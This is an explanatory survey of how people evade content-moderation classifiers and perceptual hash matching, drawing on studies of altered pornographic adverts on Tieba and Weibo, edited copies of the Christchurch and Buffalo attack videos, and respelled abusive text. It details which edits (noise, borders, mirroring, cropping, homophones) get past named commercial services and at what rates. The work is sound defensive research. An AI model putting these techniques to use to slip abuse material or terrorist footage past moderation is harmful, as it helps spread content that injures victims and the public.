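# How people evade content classifiers in practice, and what adversarial robustness benchmarks miss

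## Classifiers, evasion and the two kinds of attack

A content classifier is a program that gives a piece of content a score for belonging to a banned category and acts when the score passes a threshold. Platforms run classifiers over images, video, text and payments because they receive far more than their staff could review. A guard classifier screens a language model's inputs (an input classifier) or outputs (an output classifier). An evader is a person who alters banned content, or the way it appears, so that a classifier lets it through.

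Evasion became a research subject with email spam. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer knows the filter and looks for the easiest edit that gets a message past it. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out how much a spammer could learn just by sending test messages. In 2013, two research groups independently found that similarly calculated edits could fool neural networks that classify images, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025). Much of the work since then has been about images.

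Most of that research concerns attacks that an algorithm computes, but Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that actual attackers tend to use simple tactics instead. The two kinds of attack are easier to compare once you know how a classifier reaches a decision.

### From score to decision

Developers start with examples that reviewers have labelled, say as spam or legitimate. A training algorithm then adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the program's scores agree with the labels as often as possible. The finished program can score new items, but someone still has to choose the threshold, which is the score an item must reach before the platform acts.

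Wherever the threshold sits, some items land on the wrong side of it. A false positive is a harmless item that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a banned item that it misses. Moving the threshold trades one for the other. Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients themselves had labelled, and set each threshold at the point where the filter flagged 10% of the legitimate mail in their test set. A lower threshold would have caught more spam and flagged more legitimate mail with it. (They thought the 10% somewhat overstated the filters' errors, because the volunteers labelled inconsistently.)

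Evasion succeeds when a classifier produces a false negative, failing to flag a banned item. The evasion rate is the share of banned items missed this way, and it can only be interpreted alongside the set of items it was measured on. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach report in *Algorithmic content moderation* that Facebook counted at least 1.5 million uploads of the Christchurch mosque attacker's video in the 24 hours after the 2019 shootings, and that its systems blocked about 1.2 million of them at upload. About 20% therefore got past automatic blocking, but that figure covers one video on one day and counts edited and unedited copies together.

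### Matching against known items

Within hours of the attack, Facebook had stored fingerprints of about 800 versions of the video so that it could check each new upload against them. Gorwa and colleagues call this matching and distinguish it from classification. Matching establishes whether a file is a copy of a known file, while a trained classifier estimates whether a new file belongs to a category such as hate speech.

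An ordinary cryptographic fingerprint can't match altered copies of an image, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different fingerprint. Platforms therefore use a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint of an image or video that stays similar when the content changes slightly. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes a simple example. The program converts a picture to greyscale, shrinks it, divides it into a five-by-five grid, and writes a 1 or a 0 for each square depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average, which produces a string of 25 digits. To compare two pictures, the program can count the digits that differ and report a match if the count is below a chosen limit. The greyscaling and shrinking are a form of normalization, which means converting altered input to a standard form before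 the program analyzes it. Putting all text into lower case is another form.

Hash matching does not identify what a picture shows. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, but two very similar photographs of different hamburgers might. Hash matching also finds only images already in the database, so it always misses a newly made banned image, which a trained classifier might catch. Perceptual hashes work well despite everyday changes to a file, such as a new format, some loss of quality or a small added logo, but less well against deliberate editing.

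The maximum distance at which two hashes count as a match works like a classifier's threshold, since raising it reduces missed matches but increases false ones. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) advises that a service which sets its matching to miss as little as possible should generally have people review a larger share of the matches, because more of them will be wrong.

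### Optimized attacks

An optimized attack is an alteration found by an algorithm that searches for the change which most lowers a classifier's score. Researchers usually write the search like this:

$$\max_{d}\; L(x+d,\,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert d \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

$x$ is the original item as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and $y$ is its true label. The attacker adds $d$, a list of changes of the same length, to $x$. $L$ is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For a banned item, the loss rises as the score falls, so maximizing the loss pushes the score down. The second part of the formula is the perturbation budget, the benchmark's limit on how far an attack may change the input. $\lVert d \rVert$ is the size of the change. One common measure of size is the max norm, the largest change to any single pixel. The altered item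 $x+d$ is an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it.

Dalvi and colleagues had posed nearly the same problem in reverse. Their spammer looks for the cheapest set of edits that gets a message past the classifier, and gives up if those edits cost more than the message is worth. Later benchmarks fix the size of the change and measure how much damage an attacker can do within that limit. This makes results easy to compare but leaves out what an edit costs the attacker.

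The search method depends on what the attacker knows. In the white-box case, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient, which has one entry per pixel giving how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a one-step method that moves every pixel by the full budget $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. Stronger versions take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

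In the black-box case, the attacker can only submit items and see the classifier's output. Some attacks need the score and estimate the gradient from how it changes. Others use only the decision, flagged or not, and search along the boundary between the two. According to NIST, recent methods typically need under 1,000 queries per attack. In Lowd and Meek's early decision-only experiments on spam filters, their algorithm needed a median of roughly 9,000 to 261,000 test messages, depending on the filter and the word list, to find a disguise that changed a median of 10 to 34 words. They had designed the algorithm for ease of proof and expected that someone with knowledge of the domain would need far fewer. An attacker can also avoid querying the target by building a substitute model and running a white-box attack on that, which often works on the target too.

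White-box access is a very strong assumption about an outsider, but NIST says it is studied to test a system against the worst case. Adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted to beat the particular defence being tested, are used for the same reason. A defence that stops only attacks designed without it in mind may succeed only because the attackers didn't know about it.

### An example with four pixels

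Take an image of four pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Let the weights be $w = (2, -1, 3, -2)$ and let the classifier flag anything that scores above 1. The banned image is $x = (0.6,\ 0.4,\ 0.5,\ 0.3)$, and it scores

$$2(0.6) - 1(0.4) + 3(0.5) - 2(0.3) = 1.7$$

so the classifier flags it. Now suppose that the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight and brightens each pixel that has a negative one, by the full 0.1 each time. That gives $d = (-0.1,\ +0.1,\ -0.1,\ +0.1)$, which lowers the score by 0.8. The new image, $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.4,\ 0.4)$, scores 0.9 and passes.

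The attack worked because of which pixels it brightened and which it darkened. Of the sixteen ways to move four pixels by 0.1 each, only this one gets the image through. For example, brightening the first two pixels and darkening the last two leaves the score at 1.7, because the effects cancel.

Real images have many more pixels, which favours the attacker. The drop in score equals the budget times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels, which is $0.1 \times 2 \times 4 = 0.8$ in the four-pixel example. With 10,000 pixels, weights of size 2 and a budget of only 0.001, the drop is 20. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.2. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that many changes too small to notice can add up to one large change in the output.

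In their tests, a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of optimized ones, with a budget of 0.25 on the same 0-to-1 scale. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of optimized images. Adding random noise of the same maximum size to its training images made little difference (86.2% in one version, 90.4% in another), while training it on optimized images cut the error rate to 17.9%.

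### Simple edits, tried once or many times

A trivial transformation is an edit, such as blurring, rotating or respelling, that anyone can make with ordinary tools and without computing it against the classifier. It differs from an optimized attack in how it is made, not in how large or visible the change is.

Blurring the four-pixel image produces the same image as the optimized attack, but requires no knowledge of the classifier's weights. The blur replaces both pixels in each neighbouring pair with the pair's average. The first two pixels, 0.6 and 0.4, both become 0.5, and the last two, 0.5 and 0.3, both become 0.4. The result is $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.4,\ 0.4)$, which scores the same 0.9.

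These numbers are contrived, but a second image shows what the attacker gains by computing the change. The image $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0.7,\ 0.5)$ scores 1.5. The same blur turns it into $(0.7,\ 0.7,\ 0.6,\ 0.6)$, which scores 1.3, and the classifier still flags it. The optimized change lowers the score to 0.7. The blur works when the pattern of pixel values happens to suit the classifier's weights. The attacker derived the optimized change from those weights, so against this classifier it works on every image that scores 1.8 or less, provided the pixel values can change by the required amount.

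An evader can make up for that by trying again. If a single edit has a one-in-ten chance of getting through, and the tries are independent, ten different edits give a chance of about 65% that at least one succeeds. Similar edits tend to fail together, so the real figure would often be lower. Trying many simple edits and keeping what works falls between the two kinds of attack. It uses trivial transformations and gets the same flagged-or-not feedback as a black-box attack, but it has no algorithm that uses each result to choose the next attempt.

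This can be enough to beat a strong defence. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) took a classifier of handwritten digits that had held up against every attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.3. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle and repeated this until the classifier made a mistake, which took a median of six tries. They used no knowledge of the model and made no effort to hide the line. A second attack, which altered only the background and left the digit readable, succeeded every time.

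On a social network, unlike in experiments with handwritten digits, each attempt carries a risk. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a site might ban an account the first time it tries to upload a forbidden picture. The simplest attempt involves no editing. In what they call the test set attack, the attacker submits an unaltered item and hopes that it is one of the classifier's false negatives. Many of the defences they reviewed increased the error rate on ordinary images, which made this attack easier than it had been with no defence.

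### Keeping the meaning, hiding the edit

A perturbation budget makes sense if the attacker has to hide the edit. Gilmer and colleagues asked which attackers have to do that. They used threat models, which describe an attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and resources, and sorted attackers by the changes they can make. The most restricted attacker is given a particular item and may change it only in ways that nobody could detect. A less restricted attacker may make noticeable changes as long as the content survives. With still looser limits, an attacker may submit anything that looks like a genuine input, or anything at all that carries a given payload, such as an advertisement. Some attackers face no restrictions.

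Moderation mostly falls under the rules about content. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a program that looks for copies, and the picture has to remain watchable but need not look untouched. The viewers know the stream is pirated and will put up with odd cropping or an added border. A person who posts an intimate image to harass someone needs the victim to be recognisable, while a troll who wants to get any objectionable picture onto the site can use whichever one gets through. Image spammers draw their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. Dalvi and colleagues had described the one limit that applies to nearly all these people when they noted that a spammer will not edit an email so much that it no longer helps sell the product.

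The strictest rule requires an attacker's changes to be undetectable. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need this, and reported that they could not find a compelling example. They grant that a subtle edit can be worth having, since it is easier to deny and may last longer before anyone notices, but an attacker who cannot manage one will use an obvious edit. They describe their scenarios as sketches, so these are evidence about what evaders need but don't measure how often evaders use each method. Their argument that attackers don't need undetectable changes is hard to fault for content moderation, because the audience for banned content usually wants it, or at least has no reason to inspect it for tampering.

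The budget also measures visibility poorly. Hardly anyone notices when a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, but the change is large by every standard measure because almost every pixel now holds its neighbour's value. Two altered pictures at the same measured distance from the original can look very different, with one almost untouched and the other badly distorted. A benchmark that uses such a budget therefore leaves out some edits that people cannot see and nearly all of the edits they can see but do not mind.

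Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper who had also led the 2014 work on the one-step method, wrote a passage into it disagreeing with part of its argument. The main text suggests that a classifier with more errors overall should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that for security it matters more whether errors are easy to find, whether they repeat reliably and whether many models share them. Optimized attacks expose errors of that kind, and an attacker can exploit them however rare they are among ordinary inputs. That is a fair reason to keep studying these attacks, though it doesn't settle how much accuracy a platform should give up to resist them.

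Goodfellow's answer was to approximate the real conditions of use. The paper reproduces a comparison in which a hardened image classifier made more mistakes than an undefended one on ordinary pictures and fewer on optimized attacks. The hardened classifier did better overall only if attackers of exactly the assumed type were present at least 7.1% of the time. Finding out whether a given platform is above such a threshold requires field data, meaning records of what evaders did against deployed systems rather than attacks made by researchers.

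## Altered images and videos found on platforms

In 2018, security researchers collected 4,042,698 images from Baidu Tieba, a Chinese discussion forum platform, and Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, to look for pornographic adverts altered to get past automatic screening. Both platforms ban explicit images. *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the researchers found 4,353 such adverts. They also traced the accounts that posted them, so the study covers how the evaders behaved as well as what their images looked like.

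The researchers' software repeatedly checked the newest posts on the 63 busiest Tieba forums for four months, because explicit images there tend to disappear quickly. On Weibo, it collected images from the comments under popular accounts for eight weeks. The altered adverts made up about 0.09% of the Tieba images and 0.42% of the Weibo images. Most advertised sexual products such as videos and streaming apps, and some promoted gambling sites or drugs.

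### How Malèna finds altered adverts

An evader who alters an advert has to keep the web address, account name or QR code readable and leave enough of the picture visible to interest customers. The researchers built a detector called Malèna around these two constraints. It first discards every image that has neither text nor a QR code. In the remaining images, one neural network finds people and traces their outlines, and a second scores each person separately for explicit content. Covering the background with noise does little to help an evader, because Malèna scores only the area around each person.

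Malèna then submits each image it has flagged to four detectors, made by Google, Baidu, Clarifai and Yahoo, and keeps the image only if at least one of them fails to flag it.

The researchers tested Malèna on 250 altered adverts and 250 other images, all labelled by hand. It flagged 233 images, of which 212 were altered adverts. Its precision (the share of flagged images that were correct) was 91%, and its recall (the share of altered adverts it found) was 85%. Most of the 38 adverts it missed had text that the software failed to detect.

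That precision can't apply to the full collection. Malèna wrongly flagged 21 of the 250 other images. At that rate, it would have produced about 340,000 false alarms on 4 million images, far more than the 4,353 images in the final count. Either the test images were harder than ordinary traffic or people removed the false alarms afterwards. Yuan and colleagues call the images "confirmed", which suggests that people checked them.

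### Seven kinds of edit

Yuan and colleagues sorted the alterations into seven categories.

| Edit | Images | Share of the 4,353 |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 1,517 | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 829 | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 160 | 3.7% |
| Added texture, such as a brick pattern | 132 | 3.0% |
| Semi-transparent overlay | 46 | 1.1% |

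The shares add up to more than 100% because many images combine edits, and 816 of them (about 19%) combine at least three. Anyone can make all seven kinds of edit with an ordinary image editor, and viewers can easily see them.

To find out why the edits work, the researchers examined Yahoo's open-source detector. Its first layer detects edges, and the edits made this harder. Noise and texture add false edges, while blurring softens the real ones. The researchers also applied five of the edits, at four settings each, to 250 unaltered explicit images and ran the results through Yahoo's and Google's detectors. Both detectors did worst with colours far from skin tone, so they probably relied partly on skin colour. They also did better with right-angle rotations than with others, perhaps because their training images rarely included other angles.

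One campaign on Tieba accounted for 1,325 of the adverts, and 1,238 of those were differently edited versions of a single picture. Its operators posted them from 1,314 accounts over three months. This looks like the strategy of trying many simple edits in the hope that some get through, although it isn't clear from the data whether the operators tracked which ones did.

Posting the adverts did lead to lost accounts, as Gilmer and colleagues had suggested it would. By the end of August 2018, 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted them were banned or deleted. The risk was much lower on Weibo, where 399 of 472 accounts were still active. Some of the accounts belonged to ordinary users whose logins the advertisers had taken over, so the advertisers did not always lose their own accounts.

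The evaders altered the contact details too. Of 1,430 QR codes on the adverts, a common open-source scanner could not read 595 that still worked in WeChat, the messaging app that many of the intended customers used. The evaders needed the codes to work in the customers' app but not in the scanner they were trying to defeat, and they could check the result with their own phones.

It is unclear how far these findings extend beyond China. In a small check of 80,000 images from popular tweets, Yuan and colleagues found only six altered adverts, a rate less than a tenth of that on the Chinese platforms. They attribute the difference to China's stricter censorship, which gives advertisers more reason to disguise explicit images.

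### What the four detectors missed

Yahoo's model flagged 39.7% of the 4,353 adverts, Baidu's service 35.5%, Google's 30.1% and Clarifai's 28.5%. About 1,550 of the images, or 35.6%, got past all four.

These rates don't measure how well the detectors handle altered images in general, because an image entered the collection only if at least one detector had missed it. Suppose evaders post 1,000 altered images and each of the four detectors catches 950, a true rate of 95%. If every detector misses a different 50, the collection will hold 200 images and each detector will appear to catch 75% of them. If all four miss the same 50, the collection will hold only those, and each detector will appear to catch none. The collection also leaves out the attempts that failed because the platforms blocked the images at upload.

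Images that fooled one company's detector tended to fool the others. If the four detectors had missed images independently, about 19% of the collection would have got past all of them, but the real figure was almost twice that. The selection rule can't explain the gap, because on its own it would push the figure below 19%. A platform that ran all four detectors would therefore have caught fewer of these images than their separate rates suggest.

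A more recent laboratory test avoids the selection problem by starting from images that each service is known to flag. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) submitted 1,000 pornographic images to moderation services from Amazon, Google and OpenAI, then edited those that each service flagged. Converting the images to greyscale got between 1% and 4% of them through. Another fixed colour change got 44% past Amazon's service, 6% past Google's and 8% past OpenAI's. Random noise, limited so that the picture stayed fairly similar to the original, got between 30% and 46% through. The researchers chose these edits themselves, so the results don't show how often evaders use them or how often they succeed. But they show that current commercial services remain vulnerable to the kinds of edit that advertisers on Tieba were using in 2018, and that the same edit can be much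 more effective against one service than another.

### The search for invisible alterations

Yuan and colleagues also searched the adverts for the kind of adversarial example that dominates academic research, a clean-looking image with changes that a person would hardly notice. They found none that had got past all four detectors.

To check whether Malèna could detect optimized adversarial images, the researchers used a strong optimized attack to make 200 of them against Yahoo's model, which classified every one as harmless. Malèna caught 196. The researchers concluded that the advertisers were probably using a fixed set of edits rather than computing changes against a detector.

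Finding none among about 1,550 images still leaves room for a few. If a share $p$ of all such images were invisibly altered, the chance of seeing none in a random sample of 1,550 would be $(1-p)^{1550}$. The largest share that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{1550} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{1550} \approx 0.19\%$$

Under the rule of three, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about $3/n$ after zero cases in $n$ trials. Invisible alterations could therefore have made up as much as about 0.2% of the adverts that evaded all four detectors.

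The limit applies only to images that evaded all four detectors, and an optimized attack might well not have done so. An evader who wanted to post on Tieba would have had most reason to compute an image against whatever detector Tieba used, and that image need not fool the other three. Alecci and colleagues note that, in earlier experiments, optimized attacks transferred less well between models that differed in their design, their source of training data or the balance of categories in that data. Detectors from four companies probably differ in all of these. If Google's detector caught an image computed against Baidu's, that image would have been among the other 2,800 or so adverts in the collection, which the result of zero does not cover.

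The search for invisible changes would also have missed visible optimized attacks. Almost half of the adverts contained added noise, and people can't tell by looking whether noise was computed against a detector or came from a standard filter. Indirect evidence suggests that these evaders used filters, since they recycled the same pictures through the same few edits and the adverts still served their purpose when obviously distorted. Optimized attacks are therefore unlikely in this collection, but the search can't rule them out.

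### Copies of the Christchurch video

People who want to spread a particular video can't switch to a different one when a platform recognizes it, as advertisers can with pictures. Once the platform has a copy, it can search for that specific video. The best-documented case is the video that the Christchurch attacker livestreamed on Facebook.

Two Facebook executives described the company's response, Sonderby in *Update on New Zealand* and Rosen in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. Facebook's classifiers did not flag the livestream of the attack. According to Rosen, they would have needed large numbers of similar videos to learn from, and such videos are rare. They also had to distinguish real shootings from livestreamed video games, or reviewers would have faced thousands of false alarms. After the police alerted Facebook, it removed the original video and used a hash of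 it to find copies.

Facebook counted 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours. It blocked about 1.2 million at upload and removed the other 300,000 after people had posted them. The share that got past the block was probably higher than one in five, since the count leaves out any copies that Facebook had not found by then. Ofcom's *The Buffalo Attack* (2022) misreports these figures by adding the 1.2 million to the 1.5 million total, which already included them. By that count, more than half of the copies would have got past the block.

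Rosen attributed some of the roughly 800 versions of the video to a core group who kept uploading copies edited to defeat Facebook's matching. Other versions came from people with no such aim, who had filmed a television or computer screen with a phone, recorded their own screen, or shared a clip that a website had re-cut. Some people shared the video to condemn the attack.

The Christchurch figures can't show how often deliberate evasion succeeded. Only the core group was deliberately evading detection, and Facebook did not publish how many of the 800 versions or the 300,000 copies came from that group.

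### Why some edits defeat hash matching

A perceptual hash tolerates some changes to an image far better than others because it discards fine detail. *It's Not What It Looks Like* (Hao, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes how these algorithms typically reduce a simplified picture to a short list of broad features and round those to a string of digits. Saving a copy in another format, at another size or at lower quality mainly affects the fine detail, so the hash barely changes.

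Edits that move the scene within the frame change more digits, because each digit usually describes a fixed position. If one row of the five-by-five grid in Ofcom's simplified example is 1 1 0 0 0, bright on the left and dark on the right, mirroring the image turns it into 0 0 0 1 1. Four of the five digits change, although a viewer sees the same scene. Adding a border has a similar effect because the program shrinks the whole picture to the same grid, so the outer squares describe the border and the scene occupies only the inner ones. Cropping spreads what remains of the scene over more squares, and rotation moves the scene to different squares.

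McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, measured these effects on 250,000 photographs with six algorithms. They counted how many binary digits differed between each photograph's hash and the hash of an edited copy. For two unrelated photographs, a good algorithm should give a difference of about 50%, the rate expected by chance. With PDQ, Facebook's algorithm for images, compression changed 1% of the digits on average and enlargement 2%. Cropping changed 33%, adding a border 39% and mirroring 50%, so a mirrored copy's hash was no closer to the original's than an unrelated photograph's would be.

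NeuralHash, Apple's neural-network algorithm, did better. Adding a border changed 8% of the digits in its hashes, and mirroring changed 28%. McKeown and Buchanan took this as a sign that learned hashes may resist simple edits well. However, *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) reports that an updated version of NeuralHash still failed on mirrored, rotated and filtered images. The paper suggests training the network on edited copies so that it learns to ignore such changes.

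Tests on real police files produced much the same pattern. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, ran Facebook's image and video algorithms on 225,887 images and 3,366 videos from ten Australian child-abuse investigations. Police wanted software that recognized known material so investigators would not have to view it again. PDQ, the image algorithm, matched 99.96% of images after a change of format, but missed just over half after the researchers added a large, opaque logo, and it struggled with cropping and rotation. The video algorithm recognized every copy with a new format, size or bitrate, but coped poorly with cropping, logos and title screens added at the start.

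A platform can't simply accept looser matches to make up for this. Similar borders make the hashes of unrelated pictures more alike, because the hashes share the digits that describe the border. With the Blockhash algorithm, McKeown and Buchanan found that the hashes of two unrelated photographs differed in 49% of their digits on average, but in only 33% once both photographs had the same black border. Storing bordered copies of a banned image therefore helps catch more of them, but raises the risk of flagging a harmless picture with a similar border.

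McKeown and Buchanan suggest normalizing mirrored and bordered images before hashing them, and they cite an algorithm that rotates every image so that its darkest corner is always in the same place. PDQ can also compute extra hashes for rotated and mirrored versions of each image. Dalins and colleagues found that these extra hashes brought altered copies closer to their originals, though not close enough to match at the usual setting. Using them would also have slowed searches and produced more false matches.

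Filming a screen with a phone can combine several of the most damaging changes, even if the person isn't trying to evade detection. The edge of the screen becomes a border, the camera sits at a slight angle, and part of the picture may fall outside the frame. Many of the Christchurch copies came from a screen recording that included a browser's bookmarks toolbar.

Such copies usually keep their sound. Rosen reported that Facebook introduced an experimental system that matched soundtracks, which could identify a video whose pictures had changed too much for visual matching. Evading both systems requires altering the sound as well as the picture. Neither Rosen nor Sonderby said how many copies the audio system caught, so its contribution is unknown.

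### Later videos

Matching soundtracks can't catch still images, which made up most of the versions that companies recorded after a gunman livestreamed his attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, runs a shared database of hashes so that members can block material that others have found. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022) counts about 870 visually distinct items that members added in roughly a day, 740 of them images and 130 videos. Each item is a cluster of copies that a person would see as identical or nearly identical.

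GIFCT took the total number of variants as evidence of "significant adversarial attempts" to produce them. That may be right, but the count alone can't establish it, because accidental changes also produce distinct versions, as they did after Christchurch. A count of variants doesn't show how many copies people uploaded or how many got through.

The number of videos and images recorded varies widely from one attack to another. GIFCT's *Update on Glendale, AZ Shooting* (2020) lists 153 distinct videos, which needed just over 950 hashes in total. After shootings in Memphis in September 2022, GIFCT (2022) recorded about 49 videos and one image. For a shooting in Perry, Iowa, GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2024) lists one video and one image. Ofcom noted that the industry activated the same emergency protocol after the Buffalo and Memphis attacks, yet the Buffalo footage spread much more widely.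 It suggested that the difference was due to a small but dedicated following drawn by the attacker's ideology. If so, the amount of evasion a platform faces depends heavily on how many people care about spreading the video, and a rate measured after one attack is a poor predictor of the rate after the next.

TikTok described a more clearly deliberate effort in 2020, after a man livestreamed his suicide on Facebook. About a week later, uploads of the video to TikTok rose sharply. A TikTok executive told a British parliamentary committee that groups on the dark web had planned to spread it across several platforms. TikTok users were "splicing it, editing it and cutting it in different ways" and opening new accounts to post it, according to The Independent's *TikTok says coordinated attack behind suicide clip uploads* (2020). Facebook had encountered the same simple methods a year earlier. TikTok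 did not say how many of the edited copies its systems missed.

People who spread the Buffalo video could also avoid hash matching without editing the video, by linking to copies on other sites. Facebook told Ofcom that such links were mainly what circulated on Facebook and Instagram. Many of the smaller sites that hosted the footage did not belong to GIFCT and so could not use its database. Within five days, Tech Against Terrorism had found 105 unique copies of the video and the attacker's manifesto on 26 platforms. Better image matching on a large platform does not affect links to these copies. GIFCT had announced in 2021 that its database would also cover web addresses, but the change was not yet in place when the attack happened.

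Attackers have continued to produce footage. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists ten incidents between January and early November 2026 that involved content made by perpetrators. It lists eleven for 2019 to 2024 under the two older categories that covered such content, but the comparison is rough because GIFCT changed its definitions in 2025. The list gives dates and places but doesn't count altered copies, so it can't show whether people now make more versions of each video than they did after Christchurch or Buffalo.

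## Respelling, code words and other written evasion on social media

An evader needs only a keyboard to disguise text, but the intended audience must still be able to understand it, as with the altered adverts on Tieba. People manage both in three main ways.

Some users respell a word by putting a digit in place of a letter, doubling a vowel or inserting a symbol, and readers still recognize the original. Others replace the word with an abbreviation, a foreign word or a euphemism, such as "unalive" for "kill". Others write posts in which every word is ordinary and correctly spelled, but only people who belong to their group know what the post refers to.

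Normalization works well against changed characters because most of the original word is still there. A program can delete symbols from the middle of words, replace look-alike characters with ordinary letters and classify the result. Changed words keep less of the original, so someone has to discover each substitution and add it to a dictionary or to the training data. Normalization does nothing against insider meaning, because the text is already in its standard form. To catch it, a classifier would need information about what the words mean to the group.

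### Alterations in 2,000 messages

In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) set out to test moderation software with text altered the way people alter it in practice. They drew 2,000 messages at random from four collections: abusive tweets, spam texts reported by British phone users, comments from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, and abusive posts from Weibo. Three annotators, all fluent in English and Chinese, decided whether each message was toxic and whether its author had deliberately altered it to get past moderation. By majority vote, they judged 1,476 messages toxic and 121 of those (8.2%) deliberately altered.

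The 8.2% figure pools four very different collections, so it isn't a rate for any one platform. It also depends on annotators guessing a stranger's purpose from the text. For instance, abbreviations appeared in 15.7% of the altered messages, but people often abbreviate text messages to save typing.

The researchers sorted the alterations into eleven kinds. The most common was the homophone, a word or character replaced by one that sounds the same or similar. It appeared in 36.4% of the altered messages, but that is only about 44 messages, so the margin of error is roughly nine percentage points either way. None of the eleven kinds relies on insider meaning, but the method was unlikely to find any that did, because annotators can't label a message toxic if they don't know what it refers to.

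### How three commercial services did

The researchers then wrote a program that applies each kind of alteration to new text. It altered the twenty words most typical of each toxic collection wherever they occurred. The researchers tested moderation services from Google, Baidu and Huawei on the altered texts, using only those that each service had already flagged in their original form. The table shows how common each alteration was among the 121 messages and what percentage of the altered abusive texts each service missed.

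| Alteration | Share of the 121 | Google missed | Baidu missed | Huawei missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homophones | 36.4% | 73% | 27% | 77% |
| Abbreviations | 15.7% | 84% | 23% | 63% |
| Words from another language | 14.9% | 58% | 38% | 76% |
| Inserted symbols or letters | 13.2% | 57–73% | 0–12% | 2–56% |
| Look-alike characters | 12.3% | 19% | 28% | 76% |
| Masked characters | 7.4% | 51% | 20% | 50% |
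| Spaces inside words | 6.6% | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| Characters split into parts | 5.0% | 31% | 16% | 53% |
| Swapped characters | 4.1% | 64% | 10% | 55% |
| Harmless text added around the message | 2.5% | 42% | 25% | 0% |
| Neighbouring characters merged | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The shares add up to 119%, presumably because some messages contained more than one alteration. Google's results aren't directly comparable with those of the other two services, because the researchers appear to have given Google English text and the others Chinese text.

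Baidu and Huawei show clear signs of normalization. Inserted symbols got 0% of abusive texts past Baidu and 2% past Huawei, while inserted letters got 12% past Baidu and 56% past Huawei. Wang and colleagues point to a Baidu patent that describes rules for removing unusual characters and converting ornate ones to plain text. A program can safely delete a symbol from the middle of a word, but an extra letter might belong there. A program can also remove spaces from Chinese, which is written without spaces between words, but doing so in English would run the words together.

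These percentages leave out the texts that each service missed before anyone altered them. Baidu's service flagged only 280 of 1,000 unaltered spam messages, so 72% would have got through unchanged. Homophones got 49% of the flagged messages through. If the messages already missed would still pass after alteration, homophones raise the overall evasion rate on that set from 72% to about 86%. Google's service flagged 80% of the unaltered abusive texts, and by the same calculation, alteration raises the evasion rate on that set from 20% to about 79%. Altering text therefore matters most against a classifier that works well on ordinary text. Against a weak one, submitting the content unaltered, known as the test set attack, can work nearly as well.

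### Homophones in Chinese

Homophones are harder to normalize than inserted symbols, particularly in Chinese, where many characters share a pronunciation. A writer can replace a character with another that sounds the same, and readers recover the meaning by sounding it out. Because the replacement is also a real character, a program that looks for odd symbols won't detect it.

A program could convert the whole text to its pronunciation and search for the sound of a banned word. But it would also match every harmless word with that sound, and it would need to use the pronunciation the writer intended. Wang and colleagues note that the characters for "nine" and "dog" sound alike in Cantonese but not in Mandarin. Another character has two readings, one meaning "heavy" and the other "repetition", and each reading has its own set of homophones. Some writers also spell a Chinese word in Latin letters,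 or give only the first letter of each syllable.

The test results fit this account. Across abuse, pornography and spam, homophones got 27% to 49% of texts past Baidu's service and 47% to 77% past Huawei's, while inserted symbols got almost none past either.

Developers can also train a classifier on altered text instead of converting it back. The researchers added 300 altered texts that had fooled their own English abuse classifier to its training data. The evasion rate for homophones fell from 62.5% to 3.1%, and accuracy on ordinary text barely changed (91.5% before, 91.2% after). But the same program had produced both the training and the test examples from the same short list of words. The result shows that a classifier can learn alterations its developers already know about, but not how well it would detect new ones.

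### Text inside pictures

People can also post their text as a picture, such as a screenshot, which a text classifier can't read unless other software extracts the words first. For *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) collected 5,000 images from Twitter, Instagram, Weibo and Tieba. Three annotators answered the same two questions as in the text study and judged 240 of the images (4.8%) to be both toxic and deliberately altered.

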